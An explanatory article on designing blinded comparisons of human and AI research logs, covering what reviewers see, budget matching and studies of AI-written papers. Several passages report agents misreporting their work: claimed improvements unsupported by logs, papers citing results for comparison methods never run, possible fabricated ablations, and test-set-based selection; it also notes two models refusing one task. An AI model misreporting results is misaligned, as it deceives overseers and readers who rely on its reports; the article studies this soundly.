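# Blinded grading of human and AI research logs: how to compare research judgment without revealing the author

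## What the method is and what it is meant to show

Blinded grading of research logs is a method for comparing how well human researchers and AI agents make research decisions. A person and an agent work on the same problem, and each keeps a log of the project. Expert reviewers then score both logs without knowing which is which. If the reviewers cannot tell who wrote each log, and both sides had similar resources, a difference in scores is some evidence that one made better research decisions than the other.

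The method uses reviewers because some parts of research can only be judged by reading the work. Most tests of AI agents in research give the agent a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model, and a program checks the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point to parts of research that have no such number: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed.

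### Agents, logs and research judgment

An AI research agent is a language model that works in a loop, which can run for days. The model writes a message and an action, such as a command that starts a training run. Software called a harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses what to do next.

A research log is the time-ordered record of a research project: plans, code, experiments, results, notes and decisions. Papers on agents also call it a trajectory. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for scoring agents from their logs alone, divides the log into steps, each with an action, the resulting observation and the agent's reasoning notes. The harness routinely saves all of this. Some teams also want a summary. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, the agents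 were told to end each session with a file listing the work completed, the decisions and the reasons for them, and the files they had changed.

Human records contain less detail than agents' logs. As Shi and colleagues point out, papers tend to leave out the attempts that failed, and lab notebooks, however carefully people keep them, preserve only some of the thinking behind the work. But agents' logs also leave things out. On Shi and colleagues' measure of whether experiments yield interpretable results (from 0 to 1), Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 on one set of tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. Their explanation is that a model scores low on this measure when its record omits its reasoning. A log's grade therefore depends partly on what was recorded.

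Research judgment means the quality of a researcher's decisions about what to try, what evidence suffices, what to believe, and when to stop or change course. The codebook in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) can help reviewers find it in a log. It sorts the contents of an agent's log into hypotheses (revisable claims about the answer), tests (any action that seeks information), evidence (what those actions return) and judgments (interpretations that go beyond repeating the output). A reviewer of research judgment mainly checks whether the test suited the hypothesis and how far the interpretation went beyond the evidence.

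The logs that Kirgis and colleagues analyzed include examples of both bad and good research decisions. One agent, which was studying the personas that language models take on, had budgeted 42 hours for open-ended exploration and planned to evaluate three methods. When a quick test of one method gave some basic positive results, the agent disregarded the other hypotheses and ended its exploration after five hours. This was a bad decision, even though the code was correct. Another agent, which was trying to detect when a model's input data have shifted, had reached a negative finding when a replication on a second model seemed to reverse it. The agent made the good decision to spot-check the statistics before accepting the reversal, and it found an error.

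Neither verdict depends on how the project turned out. A run can fail at many points, so, as *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) argues, the final result alone does not show which choices were appropriate; the evaluator has to recover the context of each choice. *SciΠvot* (2026) draws its test cases from finished projects in which a senior researcher corrected a model's plan. It recovers the context by returning each case to the state of the project just before the correction, to keep later evidence out of the assessment.

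Papers also use a related term, research taste, but they define it differently. *TastyBench* uses it for the intuitions and good judgment behind a researcher's decisions throughout a project, which is close to research judgment as defined above. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) limits it to judging, before anyone knows the outcome, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. That excludes knowing when to quit, which *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lists among the qualities that agents often lack.

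### Why the agent's grade needs a human beside it

If reviewers give an agent's log 3 out of 5, the agent may have shown poor judgment, but the question may also have been very hard or the reviewers severe. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Researchers therefore compare the agent's scores with a human baseline, which is the set of scores that human researchers received on the same tasks under stated conditions.

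Published figures are easy to over-interpret when they have no human baseline. Shi and colleagues found that only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. That may be as bad as it sounds, but judging it would require the same figure for people, such as doctoral students whose every command was saved. Wang and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of model and harness on tasks designed to be easy for people and hard for agents, and the best combination succeeded on 68.3%. Their table of overall results includes no human scores, so the design assumes that the tasks are easy for people, and the size of the gap between people and agents remains unmeasured.

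*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* is a study of checking published results in quantitative social science. AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the results. Human-only teams reproduced far more, so the AI-led teams' low rate can't be explained by most of the results being impossible to reproduce.

A human baseline can also show that an agent outperforms experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well 24 human experts and 20 models directed experiments on eight machine-learning tasks. All of them had the same compute and time limits and used the same coding agent to run the experiments. Each model's result was the compute that the best human attempt on a task needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which put it ahead of the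 best experts recruited. Because the tasks were unpublished, outsiders would have had little basis for interpreting its raw scores without the human comparison.

Published human papers are a free substitute, but comparing agents' work with them measures resemblance. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) takes 152 papers as references and scores agents by how faithfully they reconstruct the human output, so an agent that found a better route than the published one would lose marks. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures how well models anticipate the directions a research community later takes, notes that a high match does not by itself imply higher research quality, nor does a low match imply lower quality.

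One human per task is also a weak baseline, because researchers differ. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) suggests measuring how much two scientists' solutions to the same task differ and using that difference as the tolerance for the agent, although the study did not do this.

Suppose the human logs in a study (the human arm) average 3.6 out of 5 and the AI logs (the AI arm) average 3.2. The people may have shown better judgment. They may also have had more time or computing power, or the draw of questions and reviewers may have favored them. Or the reviewers may have marked the AI logs down because they knew a machine had produced them, which is called the label effect. The label effect can also hide a real gap in judgment, because reviewers who are impressed that a machine did the work at all may forgive things they would not forgive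 in a colleague. Blinding means keeping reviewers from knowing whether a human or an AI did the work they grade. It addresses only the label effect, so the design also needs matched budgets and enough logs.

### Three arrangements for human review

Researchers who have people grade AI research arrange the grading in one of three ways.

In **open review**, the reviewers know that the work is an AI's. Kirgis and colleagues used this method, asking researchers with unpublished papers to grade an agent's attempt at their own research question. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) also uses it. Its raters rank several agents' attempts to reproduce a figure from a paper. They have a transcript of each run and must cite something specific they saw to support each placement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is partly blinded. Scientists receive three AI follow-ups to a paper of their own,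 in random order and without the agents' names, but the questions call each one an AI-generated paper. This hides which agent wrote each follow-up but does not remove the label effect.

Open review is good for finding out what went wrong, because the organizers can choose reviewers who know the question well and give them every file. It can also rank agents against each other, provided that any allowance reviewers make for machines is about the same for each agent. It cannot show whether a person would have done better, and knowing that the work came from a machine affects reviewers' verdicts on its absolute quality by an unknown amount and in an unknown direction.

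**Blind review without a matched human arm** puts AI work through ordinary peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the best-known case. The team behind The AI Scientist, a system that generates whole papers, submitted three of them to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

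This shows that a paper by an AI can pass peer review designed for people, with reviewers who could not simply apply a different standard to it. But acceptance is limited evidence of research judgment. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, although the workshop team disclosed all three of its submissions. The other papers submitted to a workshop are mostly by people, but they address different questions and took unknown amounts of time and money, so comparing them with the AI's paper reveals little about judgment. Reviewers also see only the finished paper, which leaves out most of the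 decisions made during the research.

**Blinded matched review** mixes human and AI work on the same tasks and hides who produced each piece. Researchers have used versions of it to compare research ideas. Kanke summarizes blind comparisons in which reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than those of expert researchers, an advantage that disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. In the blinded study in *IdeaTaste*, experts judged AI proposals that matched none of the directions the community actually took to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers.

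Only blinded matched review can show that a difference in scores comes from the researcher and not from the label or the difficulty of the task. The result is still relative to the particular people in the human arm and the time they had, so a weak human arm will make any agent look better. High scores also don't make a finding true, as the fate of those novel ideas suggests. The comparison depends on the blinding having worked, which a study has to check because differences in how agents and people write can reveal the author.

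No published study appears to have applied blinded matched review to whole research logs. The nearest work is the blinded comparisons of ideas and two other studies. *TasteVal* matched people and models closely but scored them by results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* had raters read full transcripts, but all the transcripts came from agents. There may be a study in medical journals or a company's internal files that the machine-learning literature does not mention.

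Jaffe and Sherburn read some of the transcripts, and what they found hints at what such a study might detect. In the strongest human runs, the experts used their first experiment to measure how much results vary from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant, even though the best model in their paper beats the experts on compute. Their reading was informal, with no blinded scores to support it. The method is designed to test whether independent reviewers would see the same weakness without knowing whose transcript they were reading.

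### The running example

The example from here on is an invented study, and any results quoted from it are made up. It has 12 machine learning research questions, each small enough that a competent researcher could make real progress in days. For example, one question might be whether removing near-duplicate documents from a small language model's training data reduces how much text the model later repeats word for word. One human researcher and one AI agent work separately on each question, which gives 24 logs, 12 from humans and 12 from agents. Four of the study's 16 reviewers grade each log, so there are 24 × 4 = 96 reviews, and each reviewer writes 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

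The organizers proceed in this order:

1. They decide what the reviewers will see, which here is the whole log.
2. They write the 12 questions and set the time, money, compute and tools for both arms (budget matching).
3. The humans and the agents do the research, and software records both as fully as it can.
4. The organizers convert all 24 logs into one fixed format, the common record, and remove or rewrite whatever gives the author away.
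5. They fix the scoring sheet and the plan of analysis, then assign six logs to each reviewer.
6. The reviewers score the decisions in each log.
7. Once a reviewer's scores are in, the reviewer guesses for each log whether a human or an AI did the work. From these authorship guesses the organizers compute a blinding index, a number that shows how far the blinding failed.
8. The organizers compare the two arms question by question, and estimate how much of any difference could come from the label effect.

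## Choosing what reviewers are shown: a proposal, one decision, a finished paper or the whole log

The organizers of the running example chose to show reviewers the whole log. Three other options would have taken less work: a proposal written before any experiment, a single decision together with the record that led up to it, or the finished paper. The choice limits what the scores can measure. If reviewers see only proposals, the study can compare how well people and agents plan, but not how they react when an experiment fails.

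### Proposals

A proposal contains the decisions a researcher makes before there are any results: which question to ask, which method to try, what to compare it with, and what to do if the method doesn't work. People can write one in a day and reviewers can grade one in half an hour, so a study can include many of them.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each wrote one idea on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy. All the ideas had to concern new ways of prompting language models, because such projects need little computing hardware. An AI agent running on the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one idea on the same topic for each human idea. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per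 topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked the distinct ones. A member of the research team also picked a third set of 49 ideas from the agent's output by hand.

The people and the agent filled in the same template, which included a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent an average of 32 minutes on each.

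The reviewers rated the AI ideas, which were the agent's own top picks, as more novel than the human ideas. The average novelty scores were 5.64 and 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), and the human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, but neither of these differences was significant.

Two other findings suggest caution about what a proposal's grade measures. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so a plan's grade seems to depend mostly on how interesting the plan would be if it worked. Reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. The team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and found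 that the other half's verdicts matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

The human ideas were also weaker than the phrase "expert ideas" suggests. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers rated their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study compared these middling ideas with the highest-ranked of several thousand generated by a machine.

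### Proposals after someone has carried them out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one proposal each to test whether the reviewers had judged the proposals correctly. Each researcher was assigned an idea at random within their preferred topics, and didn't know whether it came from an AI agent, which had produced 24 of the ideas, or from a person, as the other 19 had. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each submitted a four-page paper and the code, and 58 reviewers graded both blind, taking about 52 minutes per review.

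The same ideas now had two sets of scores:

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points and that of the human ideas by 0.63, a significant difference (p = 0.004). The human ideas finished 0.56 points ahead, but that lead was not significant when the team counted each project once. The study suggests that the AI ideas had looked better on paper than they turned out to be, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

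Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why the scores fell. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that hardly anyone had raised before. One reviewer was excited that an AI proposal included recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate the results. The person carrying it out replaced them with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the project down for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ones lost a human evaluation this way. This explains only a little of the gap, since removing all six left the conclusions unchanged.

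In most cases, scores for the proposals correlated only weakly with scores for the finished projects. For AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores was moderately negative. Expert grades of plans are therefore not a reliable way to tell which plans will work.

Carrying out the ideas still tests only one part of research judgment. People ran the experiments in both arms, so the study compares only the ideas. It doesn't show whether an agent would have noticed that a method was failing. The AI ideas also came from a model that is now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, although reviewers' tendency to overrate an untested plan probably hasn't changed much.

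The two studies used almost the same amount of reviewer time, just under 160 hours each (298 reviews of 32 minutes and 181 reviews of 52.5 minutes). The main expense was the research. The 43 researchers worked about 4,400 hours in total, which comes to about $114,000 before computing costs at the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus each.

### One decision at a time

A study can also stop a project partway through, show the record up to that point, and compare what a person and a model would do next. Unlike a proposal, the choice of next step shows how a researcher responds to evidence.

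Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a comparison of this kind. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, pursuing a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models received the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

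The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

The 64% figure does not prove that the model had better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Anthropic itself says the comparison is not like for like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

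The overall win rate depends heavily on which moments are chosen. Suppose research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves. If strong moves made up 32% of the total, its overall win rate would be 0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 50%. If they made up more than that, the researchers would win more often than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives no figure for how common each kind is, so we can't tell from these results who chooses better in ordinary work.

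Giving the judge information about the outcome causes another problem. That information showed that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had carried out the model's step, so it had no chance to fail. A sensible risk that failed would count against the researcher, while an equally risky suggestion from the model might look fine. Si and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this, since their reviewers rated untested ideas higher than tested ones. On the 127 strong moves, hindsight would have helped the researcher instead. Part of the gap between 64% and 20% may therefore come from the judge's information about the outcome.

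The judge was a Claude model grading other Claude models, so Anthropic used the 127 strong moves to check for bias. The low win rate on those moves rules out a judge that always prefers a Claude model's suggestion, but not one with a weaker preference that matters when two suggestions are about equally good.

The researchers were working with Claude at the time, so they were not an unaided human baseline. Claude's earlier output may have prompted some of the detours. The researchers were also in the middle of a job and may have typed a quick instruction, whereas the model's only task was to propose a good next step.

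The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people. Every model was given the same kind of test on the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that newer models choose better next steps in this situation. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A blinded study of single decisions could avoid most of these problems. The organizers would choose the decision points by a rule that ignores how the project turned out, such as taking every point at which a main experiment returned its result. A person and an AI agent, neither of whom had worked on the project, would each write a next step from the same record under the same time limit. Human reviewers would then grade both steps without knowing who wrote them or how the project ended.

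One limitation would remain, because by stopping the project at a chosen moment, the organizers tell both sides that there is a decision to make. In real research, people and agents have to notice that for themselves. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent that cut its exploration short might have chosen better if someone had interrupted it and asked what it should do next.

How long a review takes depends on how much of the record the reviewer needs to read. An early decision may take a few minutes to understand, but a late one can depend on weeks of earlier results. The organizers can save time by writing a summary, but then they choose which evidence the reviewer sees as relevant, and picking out the relevant evidence is part of what the study is trying to grade. They can also save time by taking several decisions from the same project, so that each reviewer learns the background only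 once.

### Finished papers

Experienced reviewers already know how to grade a paper. They can judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported evidence and whether the author made fair comparisons, but they can't see failed attempts the author left out or how many versions of an experiment came before the one in the paper.

The workshop test of The AI Scientist shows both the appeal of papers and their limits. The system's second version, The AI Scientist-v2, wrote papers for a 2025 ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed negative results. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company's own account, reports that the reviewers knew 3 of the 43 submissions were by an AI. Only 7% of the papers were by an AI, so a reviewer had little reason to suspect any particular one. In the running example, half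 the logs are by agents, so reviewers will be more inclined to guess.

The successful paper ranked in about the top 45% of submissions, and the other two fell below the bar for acceptance. The team had decided in advance to withdraw any AI paper after review, so the organizers never did the meta-review, the final check at which they could still have rejected the successful paper. They said they would very probably have accepted it.

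One acceptance out of three is hard to interpret. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each AI paper had had the same 70% chance, there would still have been about a 22% chance of one or none getting in. The result is therefore consistent with papers of ordinary workshop standard or well below it. The German broadcaster DW quotes the machine-learning professor Jakob Macke as saying that not all scientists regard such a workshop paper as properly peer-reviewed.

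People also had more influence on the papers than the reviewers could see. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, they did not change the text or the experiments, but they kept the most promising outputs at each stage and then selected three manuscripts. The paper argues that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three manuscripts among many others, at a higher total cost. That is a fair point about whether an AI can write an acceptable paper, but the filtering is a serious problem for a study of research judgment, because choosing which line of work to continue is one of the decisions under test, and here people made it. The 2024 study of proposals hints at how much such a choice can matter. The AI ideas that a person picked averaged 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the ideas the agent ranked highest.

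The team's own review of the three papers also covered the code. Sakana AI says the team found citation errors, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher, and recommended repeating each selected experiment several times. They concluded that none of the papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference.

Other companies have since reported similar successes. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* mentions the company Intology's claim that its system Zochi got a paper through review for the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference. People were again involved, verifying Zochi's results before submission and handling the correspondence with reviewers.

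### Papers with the code and logs behind them

Reviewers can learn more if they receive the files behind a paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 117 papers by three coding agents: Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, with only short guidelines.

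First, an AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored each paper on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 it gave a typical human submission to ICLR. The three agents then acted as reviewers, with access to the code, logs and results as well as the paper. Two of the researchers also inspected every paper and its files.

| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their own files | Papers with too few experiments |
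|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

A mismatch meant that the paper's numbers differed from the saved results, or that the paper described settings or components missing from the code. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported results for comparison methods that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

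The fall in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Different AI reviewers produced the two columns, so some of the fall may come from stricter reviewers rather than the extra files. The reviewer that saw only manuscripts was also poor at telling good papers from bad. It scored accepted human papers 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. No human papers were reviewed with code and logs. Their scores might have fallen too, since published research also contains errors that can't be found without opening the files.

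The researchers' inspection is more convincing, because anyone can check whether a number in a paper matches the saved output. Claude Code appeared clearly better than Codex when judged from the manuscripts alone. With the files, their average scores were almost equal, and Codex had far fewer mismatches, which reviewers who saw only the papers would have missed.

### The whole log

A whole log shows the order of events as well as the code and results. Reviewers can see what the researcher knew at each decision, which ideas they dropped and why, and how many attempts they made before the one they reported.

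The number of attempts can change what a result means. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, on classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule. They invented the task so that it couldn't have been in either system's training data. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for a final check. If a system runs ten variants and reports the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck. The paper may still look sound to a reviewer who hasn't seen the other nine variants in the log.

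Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model could detect four kinds of flaw, including this one. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, little better than chance if flawed and sound cases are equally common, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. This is probably the closest existing evidence that logs help a reviewer, but it comes from a model that can read thousands of lines without getting tired. Human reviewers might miss flaws that the model detected, or notice bad decisions that don't fit any of the four categories.

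Reviewers cannot detect some failures without the record of the work. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer with only the text could not tell if an agent had fabricated all its ablations, the experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether that part matters. A human reviewer with only the text would have much the same problem.

The main drawback of logs is reading time. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study ran for an average of 4 to 13 hours per paper, and the people in the 2025 study by Si and colleagues worked for about 100 hours per project. There seems to be no published figure for how long an expert needs to grade the complete record of such a project. In the running example, 96 reviews would take about 51 hours for proposals, at 32 minutes each, or 84 hours for short papers with code, at 52.5 minutes each. If a log took three hours,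 which is only a guess, the total would be 288 hours, or 18 hours for each of the 16 reviewers. The organizers should time a few people on trial logs before promising reviewers a workload.

Reviewers may also be tempted to skip to the end of a long log and grade the result. Even careful readers will know how the project turned out by the time they score its early decisions, so they have the same hindsight problem as Anthropic's judge. The organizers can reduce this problem by dividing each log at its main decisions. Reviewers read up to a decision, score it, and only then open the next part, and they can't change the earlier score. This takes little extra time because reviewers have to read the log in order anyway.

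A whole log also contains many more clues to its author than a proposal or a paper does, including typing errors, working hours and the speed of replies. These clues make blinding harder and are the strongest reason to show reviewers less material when that would be enough to answer the question.

### Matching the material to the question

Reviewers should see the decisions the study is about and the evidence the researcher had when making them. If more than one kind of material includes both, the organizers should choose the one that takes the least time to read.

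| Question | What to show reviewers | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the more promising plans? | Proposals | About 32 minutes |
| Whose plans work better? | Projects that people have carried out from the proposals, with the same rules for both arms | About 52 minutes, plus the research itself |
| Who responds better to a given result? | Single decisions, selected without regard to the outcome, with the ending hidden | Depends on how much of the record the reviewer needs |
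| Who produces sounder finished work? | Papers with their code and result files | About 52 minutes for a four-page paper |
| Who runs a project better, including when to stop or change course? | Whole logs, in parts | Unknown, probably hours |

The running example is about who runs a project better, so its reviewers need the logs. A researcher working on the question about near-duplicate documents might find a promising effect in the first small model, fail to find it in a second, and then have to decide whether to run a third or report that the effect is unreliable. A proposal can't contain that decision, and a paper might mention only the first model. If the organizers could pay for only an hour per review, they would do better to show reviewers three or four decisions from each log, chosen by a fixed rule, than to give them the whole log and let them skim it.

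## Giving humans and agents the same task and comparable budgets

The organizers need people and agents to produce their logs under comparable conditions. The conditions can't be identical, because people have to sleep, while an agent can run overnight or as ten copies at once. The organizers have to choose which differences to remove and then report the rest.

### Who the humans are

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how well people and models direct experiments, and they set a strong human baseline. The experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, whereas each model's result was an average of several runs.

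That is a sensible way to find out whether a model beats the best person available. It works less well for comparing typical decisions, because the best of several attempts depends partly on luck. In the running example, the organizers keep every log.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the problems in the study. The participants had an average of 2.5 years of experience. Chen and colleagues caution that researchers at leading AI companies may have stronger incentives and more time and resources to develop ideas than these participants did.

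Pay affects who signs up and probably how hard they try. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, cut its rate from $150 to $50 for a study of programmers and thinks the cut changed who was willing to take part. An hourly wage gives people little reason to make good decisions, so a bonus for logs that receive high grades would help.

Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they generate before acting, so the organizers also choose the agent's level of effort. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.0 used its compute more efficiently when it generated more reasoning. If a study pairs well-paid experts with a model on a low setting, part of any gap in scores may come from the setting.

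### How to word the question

Humans and agents should get the same written task, word for word. *ResearchGym* (2026), which turns published papers into research tasks, has rules for what the text should contain. The task writer copies the source paper's research goal and motivation unchanged, keeps only the experimental settings that a new method might need, and lists the measures of success. The writer also includes the table of results for earlier methods, but deletes the rows for the paper's own method and adds an empty row for the new one. The researcher then knows which results to beat but gets no hint about the paper's method.

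A precise target can make a task too easy for a study of research judgment, because it settles some of the decisions in advance. If the goal of the task on near-duplicate documents were the lowest possible rate of word-for-word repetition, the researcher could try different things and check the rate after each one. A researcher who instead has to determine whether removing near-duplicates reduces repetition, and say how confident they are in the answer, must choose a measure, decide how many models to train, and judge when the evidence is good enough.

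A less precise task may be harder for agents. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks to hide how they would score the results. Opus 5.0 was about as efficient with compute as the best human attempt on the original versions (a ratio of 1.12) and about half as efficient on the rewritten ones (0.54). With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not try the rewritten tasks, so their efficiency might have dropped just as much.

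Even when the instructions are identical, people tend to ask more questions than agents do. Jaffe and Sherburn let both people and models ask a language model how their experiments were progressing. People asked questions in every run, with a median of 28. Models asked questions in 69% of their runs, with a median of 4 in those runs. If the organizers of the running example answered people's questions about the task itself, the people would have instructions that the agents lacked. It would be better to try the wording on a few outside researchers, include answers to their questions in the instructions, and then give no further explanations to anyone.

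### What each side already knows

An agent starts with broad knowledge of the published literature, while a human specialist knows one part of it more deeply, along with practical lessons that nobody has written down. The organizers can't equalize this knowledge and probably shouldn't try, since knowing the field is part of being a good researcher. But they need to make sure that neither side already knows the answer to the task.

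For the agent, this means choosing questions whose answers are neither on the web nor in the model's training data. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours creating each of their unpublished tasks from scratch. The organizers can also test the model on each question without tools and drop any it can already answer. Among the humans, whoever proposed a question shouldn't work on it, because they may have thought about it for months or run a pilot experiment.

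Preparation time is easier to match. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short review before the task began. In the study by Chen and colleagues, four agents surveyed the literature before five others began the research. On one problem, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7% without it. Each condition was run only once, so the difference may be chance, but giving reading time to only one arm would be unwise. In the running example, both arms receive the same ten papers, and reading time counts toward the budget.

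### Which tools each side may use

The simplest rule is to give humans and agents the same hardware, data, starting code and internet access. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which compared experts and agents on machine-learning engineering, gave each participant a starting solution, a machine with one to six graphics processors (GPUs), and a way to check their score.

Even with equal access, an agent may write a script in a minute that takes a person an afternoon, so the person makes fewer research decisions in the same time. Jaffe and Sherburn's study removed this difference in coding speed by having people and models use the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers did not tell the coding agent whether its instructions came from a person or a model. They also forbade it to fill significant gaps in an experiment plan, suggest experiments or interpret results, and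 a separate model checked its reports for advice.

This arrangement could have hurt the models' performance, since they couldn't see the code. But when Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself, it did about as well as when it worked through the coding agent. They describe no similar test with people.

A shared coding agent would also make the logs look more alike, because the same program would write the code and reports in both arms. But reviewers would learn little about how the researcher debugs, for example whether the researcher would trace a surprising result to an error in the code.

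Agents may also refuse a task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, and the researchers treated those results as missing. In the running example, the organizers should give the agent all 12 questions before hiring 12 people.

### Whether the humans may use AI

Banning AI to measure human judgment can distort who takes part and which tasks they submit. In a study that METR began in August 2025, 57 experienced programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. A growing share of programmers didn't want to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI.

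METR concluded that its data were an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up programmers. Researchers may react differently, but machine-learning researchers also write a lot of code, and many would probably object to a ban on AI. In the running example, the organizers choose the questions, so participants can't hold back tasks, but they can still decline to take part or drop out. METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments and possibly higher pay to improve compliance.

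Banning AI tools would also make the human arm unrealistic. If most researchers now use AI to write code, a person without it would spend much of the 40 hours on coding they normally delegate.

Allowing any use of AI creates a worse problem, because a person could paste the question into the same model that powers the agent and follow its advice. Reviewers would be comparing the model's judgment with itself, and the two arms could get similar scores even if the person's own judgment was much better or worse than the model's. An unrestricted human arm is still useful to an employer who wants to know whether adding a person to an agent improves the work, but the study should call that arm a human–AI team.

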